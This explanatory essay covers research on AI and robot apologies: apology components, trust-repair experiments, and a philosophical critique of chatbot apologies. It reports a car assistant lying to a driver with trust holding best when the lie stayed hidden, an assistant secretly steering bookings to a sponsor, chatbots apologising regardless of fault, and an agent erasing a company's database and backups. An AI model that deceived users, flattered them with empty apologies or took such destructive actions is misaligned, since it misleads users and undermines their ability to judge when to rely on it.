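|---|---|
| Cue | "I'm sorry." |
| Affirmation | "The flight I booked lands at 4 p.m., and your meeting starts at 2." |
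| Responsibility | "That was my mistake." |
| Explanation | "I took Tuesday as the date of travel and looked only for the lowest fare." |
| Moral admission | "It was wrong to spend your money without checking." |
| Regret | "I wish I had asked when you needed to arrive." |
| Repair | "I can cancel this ticket and book the €95 flight that lands in the morning." |
| Reform | "From now on, I'll ask for an arrival time before I book." |
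| Petition | "Please forgive the mistake." |
| Dialogue | The assistant asks whether the morning flight suits the traveller and uses the answer |
| Engagement | Its wording shows concern about the meeting |
| Demonstration | It rebooks the flight, and asks about arrival times on the next trip |

Few apologies need all twelve. A traveller in a hurry would probably prefer "Sorry, this flight lands after your meeting. Shall I swap it for the €95 one that arrives in the morning?"

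To apologise properly, a system has to detect the offence (unless the user reports it), work out what was at fault, explain the cause and change its behaviour. A language model can write every sentence in the table without doing any of this. The Lisbon assistant, for example, would have to notice that the flight arrives too late, trace this to its own reading of the request rather than a change in the timetable, say what it misread, and handle the next booking differently.

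### What the experiments found

Of the 85 works in the review, 66 report research with human participants and only two are technical. The review therefore covers much more evidence on how people receive an apology than on how a system could determine that it should apologize.

Systems that take responsibility usually recover better than those that blame someone else, and outright denial tends to do worst. But one pair of studies found that accepting blame helped human-like agents, while machine-like agents did better when they blamed something external. People disliked systems that blamed the user, though in one experiment this made people less likely to follow advice they should have rejected.

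The results for explanations are more mixed. Some studies found that an explanation reduced distrust, others found that it helped only alongside an expression of regret or when it came from a human-like robot, and one found that a promise to improve worked better. The content of the explanation may account for some of these differences. In an experiment described in the review, Kraus and colleagues compared three versions. "Something went wrong" did no better than no explanation, and "I was confused for a moment" did significantly worse. Only "my sensor information was unclear" improved trust, liking, acceptance and willingness to use the system.

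Studies of when to apologise also produced conflicting results. In an early emergency experiment, people were more likely to follow a robot that had delayed its apology than one that had apologised straight after its mistake. A later study of customer service found that a delayed apology from a chatbot could leave people less satisfied. One proposed explanation, which nobody had tested directly, is that an apology's effect fades, so a late apology seems to work better only because researchers measure trust soon after it.

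The best kind of apology also depends on how serious the error is. In two similar studies, people responded well to a humorous apology and a "cute" one when an error made someone miss a morning workout, but a conventional apology worked better when the error made them late for work.

Some findings may conflict because researchers have used the same label for different things. They have counted "I'm really sorry", a plea for forgiveness and a robot covering its face as expressions of regret. "Repair" can mean replacing the wrong meal, but in many studies it meant advice such as "Please try again", which leaves the work to the user.

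Harland and colleagues found no study with human participants that directly tested demonstration, in which the system does what it promised. In one experiment, a robot that had collided with people apologised and asked whether they were okay. It would have worked more slowly from then on if anyone had said no, but everyone said yes, so it never slowed down.

### An agent that apologises and changes its priorities

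Harland and colleagues had already built an agent that changes its behaviour after an apology, in a 2023 paper that introduced a method called Act-Assess-Apologise. They tested it on a simulated robot that has to collect rubbish from a living room and return home. The room's layout forces the robot to push a table out of place or run over a cat's tail, and it doesn't know which of these the user minds.

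The robot first learns a range of behaviours over 4,000 practice runs. It then repeats three steps:

1. Act: it takes an action that fits its current priorities.
2. Assess: it checks whether the user is upset. If so, it looks for a harm that has just begun, such as the table moving, and attributes the user's reaction to that harm.
3. Apologise: it names the harm, says that it will try to avoid it in future, and gives that harm a higher priority from then on.

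The robot sets priorities with thresholds rather than weights. A threshold is the score it tries to reach on an objective before it considers anything else. The robot checks the job first, then the table, then the cat, and compares scores above the thresholds only to break ties. Finishing the job earns 50 points, each step costs 1, and each harm costs 50. In one of the two layouts, the main choices are:

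| Route | Job | Table | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 45 | −50 | 0 |
| 15 steps | 35 | 0 | −50 |

Suppose the thresholds are 35 for the job and −50 each for the table and the cat. Both routes meet all three, so the job score breaks the tie and the robot takes the quick route. If the user gets upset about the table, the robot apologises and raises the table's threshold to 0. Now only the 15-step route meets all three.

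However, none of the trained robots learned that efficient route. When the user cared only about the table, apologising raised the share of runs that left it in place by 70 to 90 percentage points from four of the eight starting settings. But the share in which the robot finished its job fell by 70 points, because it often protected the table by abandoning the rubbish. Harland and colleagues consider this desirable when a harm would be serious, but a user who wanted a tidy room might not think a moved table is serious enough.

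The method worked better in the other layout, where the quick route disturbed the cat. When the user cared only about the cat, the robot learned from its apologies and, with most starting settings, avoided disturbing the cat in nearly every run. It displaced the table instead and usually still finished the job.

A user in the same layout who minded both harms got much less from the apologies. The robot kept protecting the table, and it disturbed the cat and apologised in all 800 runs. Its template for repeated offences included a statement that it couldn't improve any further. This was useful because it gave the user a reason to keep the cat out of the room, but the robot's behaviour didn't improve.

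The accuracy of its apologies averaged 99% for that user, but only 9% in the first layout for a user who minded about the cat. The 9% appears to count settings that produced no apologies as zero, though accuracy was still only 8% to 29% in the settings that did produce them.

The simulation also made detection easy. The robot could read the user's mood perfectly, and the user got upset only about harms on the robot's list. A real person might frown at a phone message just as the robot nudges the table, and the robot would apologise for a nudge the person hadn't noticed. No people took part, so the results don't show whether anyone would trust the robot more after it apologised and changed its behaviour.

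### After several failures

An apology may also lose its effect when failures continue. In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises from a robot co-worker that made repeated mistakes. The study had 240 participants, according to a summary by Innovation Toronto. Harland and colleagues report that the robot completed two tasks before each error and made three errors in ten attempts. None of the four responses fully restored people's trust, and denial again seemed to do worst.

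In a University of Michigan news release, Robert says the results support the adage "three strikes and you're out". Esterwood adds that a robot should master a task before it tries to repair someone's trust. Wadley reports in *Robot* that Esterwood also worries people may give up on a robot before it can show it has improved.

Whether trust should have recovered fully is debatable. When people first rated the robot, they had seen it succeed twice without failing. By the end, it had failed three times in ten. Someone whose trust returned to its original level would have been ignoring good evidence, so part of the loss looks like better calibration. A robot that stopped making mistakes might have won back more trust, but the experiment didn't include one.

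People's attitudes toward working with robots may affect which response repairs trust. Esterwood and Robert examined this in *Having the Right Attitude*. The review reports that people with more positive attitudes recovered more trust after an apology, an explanation or a promise. Denials showed the opposite trend and worked best among people with strongly negative attitudes. Even if a denial restores trust, it is a poor repair when the robot did make the mistake.

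### Trust that the system has not earned

Most studies of AI apologies treat recovered trust as a success, but an apology can restore trust in a system that is no more reliable than before. Suppose an assistant gets 10 of 100 bookings wrong, and its user checks 50 bookings and catches 5 errors. If an apology persuades the user to check only 20, they will catch 2 errors and miss 8.

Promises to improve are especially risky if the system doesn't then get better. Harland and colleagues describe an experiment by Albayram and colleagues in which a system responded to its errors with either "I promise to do better next time" or "I cannot do better than this". The promise raised trust more at first, but trust fell substantially when the system's performance didn't change. People who heard the franker message were less frustrated and found it more believable.

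In another study, the system warned that poor image quality might make it less accurate in the next round. People rated its integrity higher, and there was weak evidence that their trust better matched its ability. Yet most still expected it to improve, so even a plain warning may not fully correct people's expectations.

Dishonesty is a worse problem. In an experiment by Rogers and colleagues, a car's voice assistant falsely told a driver in an emergency that police were ahead, to keep the driver from speeding. The review says twice that trust held up best when the assistant didn't admit the lie, but elsewhere that an apology with an explanation did better. If silence does work best, a company that judges repairs only by trust has a reason to hide the truth. The same reasoning would lead the travel company to say nothing about its sponsor.

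A better measure would compare what users rely on a system to do with what it does well. Harland and colleagues found one study that made this comparison, the one with the warning about image quality.

### The objection that chatbots can only go through the motions

The philosophers Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* (2025) that a chatbot can offer only a rote apology, like the recording that apologises for the wait when someone calls their bank. They contrast this with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, in which a person accepts blame for a specific wrong, regrets it, and commits to reform and redress.

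In one of their examples, from October 2024, a user opened a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by saying that its wrong answer a few days earlier had cost them $130. Copilot said it was really sorry, that it understood how frustrating this could be, and that it wanted to make things right, but it had to ask what the topic had been. It apologised even though it had no way to identify the answer or check whether it was wrong. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations might do better.

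Magnus and colleagues argue that someone who says "I apologise" is taking a stance towards the person they wronged, rather than describing the world. They argue that chatbots lack the first-person attitudes this requires, and can't make or keep moral commitments. In their view, a chatbot that performs better after apologising has not had a change in attitude.

A user might instead pretend that the chatbot is sorry. Magnus and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that pretending a chatbot makes assertions can be useful, because the user may learn something true about the world. But pretending that it is sorry only adds to a fiction about the chatbot.

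They also point out that chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. An apology therefore gives the user almost no information about whether the chatbot was at fault. Suppose half of all complaints are justified, and a chatbot apologises for 95% of those and 90% of the others. After an apology, the chance that the complaint was justified is only about 51%. If the chatbot instead apologised for 90% of justified complaints and 10% of unjustified ones, the chance would be 90%.

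Much of an apology's practical value doesn't depend on remorse. If an assistant books the wrong flight, telling the user that it lands two hours after their meeting starts is just as useful if the assistant feels nothing, and so is providing a new ticket. The objection that a machine feels no remorse is strongest against expressions of regret, admissions of moral fault and requests for forgiveness, which an assistant can leave out.

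Magnus and colleagues concede that a better chatbot might credibly signal that it will avoid similar errors, warn users not to rely on it when it is unreliable, and apologise only when it has done something wrong. They still see a risk that users will mistake its words for real remorse.

That risk is hard to avoid if people like apologetic chatbots. Magnus and colleagues report that users preferred apologies with explanatory detail and empathy in a 2025 test with language models by Ashktorab and colleagues, a team that included all three philosophers. This preference doesn't show that the apologies helped anyone decide when to rely on the model, since an empathetic apology, like praise for a weak business plan, may please users without helping them.

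Another objection, from Kureha, is that it is wrong for an AI system to apologise because this draws attention away from the people who made it. Harland and colleagues, who discuss this argument, reply that with advanced systems there may be no one clearly responsible, and that users can tell a system's error from a company's misconduct. The reply is plausible when a model misreads a date in a way nobody could have foreseen. It fails for the sponsored flight, because the travel company wrote the instruction and users normally can't see it. An assistant that says "my mistake" in that case takes the blame for the company's choice.

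### Undoing, confirming and inspecting

A company can also build features into the product that make repair easier, such as an undo option, a request for confirmation before the assistant acts, or a way for users to inspect the assistant's standing instructions. How well these features work depends on the kind of misalignment.

| Measure | Flight lands too late | Sponsor's flight | No ticket bought |
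|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | Works if the traveller notices in time | Refunds this booking, but the next may be sponsored too | Nothing to undo |
| Confirm before acting | Works if the message shows the arrival time | Shows the price, but perhaps not the cheaper flight | Helps only if the assistant says that it hasn't booked anything |
| Inspect standing instructions | Little help | Reveals the sponsorship | Helps if the instructions list what the assistant can do |

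Undoing a mistake doesn't require anyone to have predicted it. It interrupts the user only after something goes wrong, so it suits frequent, minor actions. But someone has to notice the mistake in time, and some actions, such as the command that erased PocketOS's database and its backups, can't be undone.

Confirmation is better suited to actions that are hard to reverse, but its wording affects whether the user notices a mistake. "Book the €60 flight on Tuesday?" repeats the assistant's misreading, and a traveller in a hurry will probably agree. Mentioning the arrival time, as in "This flight lands at 4 p.m. Book it?", gives them a chance to catch the error.

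An agent can't write a reliable confirmation message if it misunderstands what it is about to do. The agent at PocketOS might have asked for permission to delete a test volume. A warning from the cloud provider that the volume held live data and backups would have been much more useful, because it wouldn't have depended on the agent's belief.

Of the three measures, only inspecting the standing instructions would directly expose the travel company's deal with its sponsor. Deployers have some good reasons for secrecy. For example, a bank may not want to publish its rules for detecting fraud. But deployers could still publish the instructions that affect which products an assistant recommends.

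Publishing an assistant's instructions doesn't guarantee that it follows them, so users would also need to see how it behaves, for example through a list of the flights it considered and their prices.

Disclosure also leaves the conflict in place, since only the company can stop telling its assistant to favour the sponsor.
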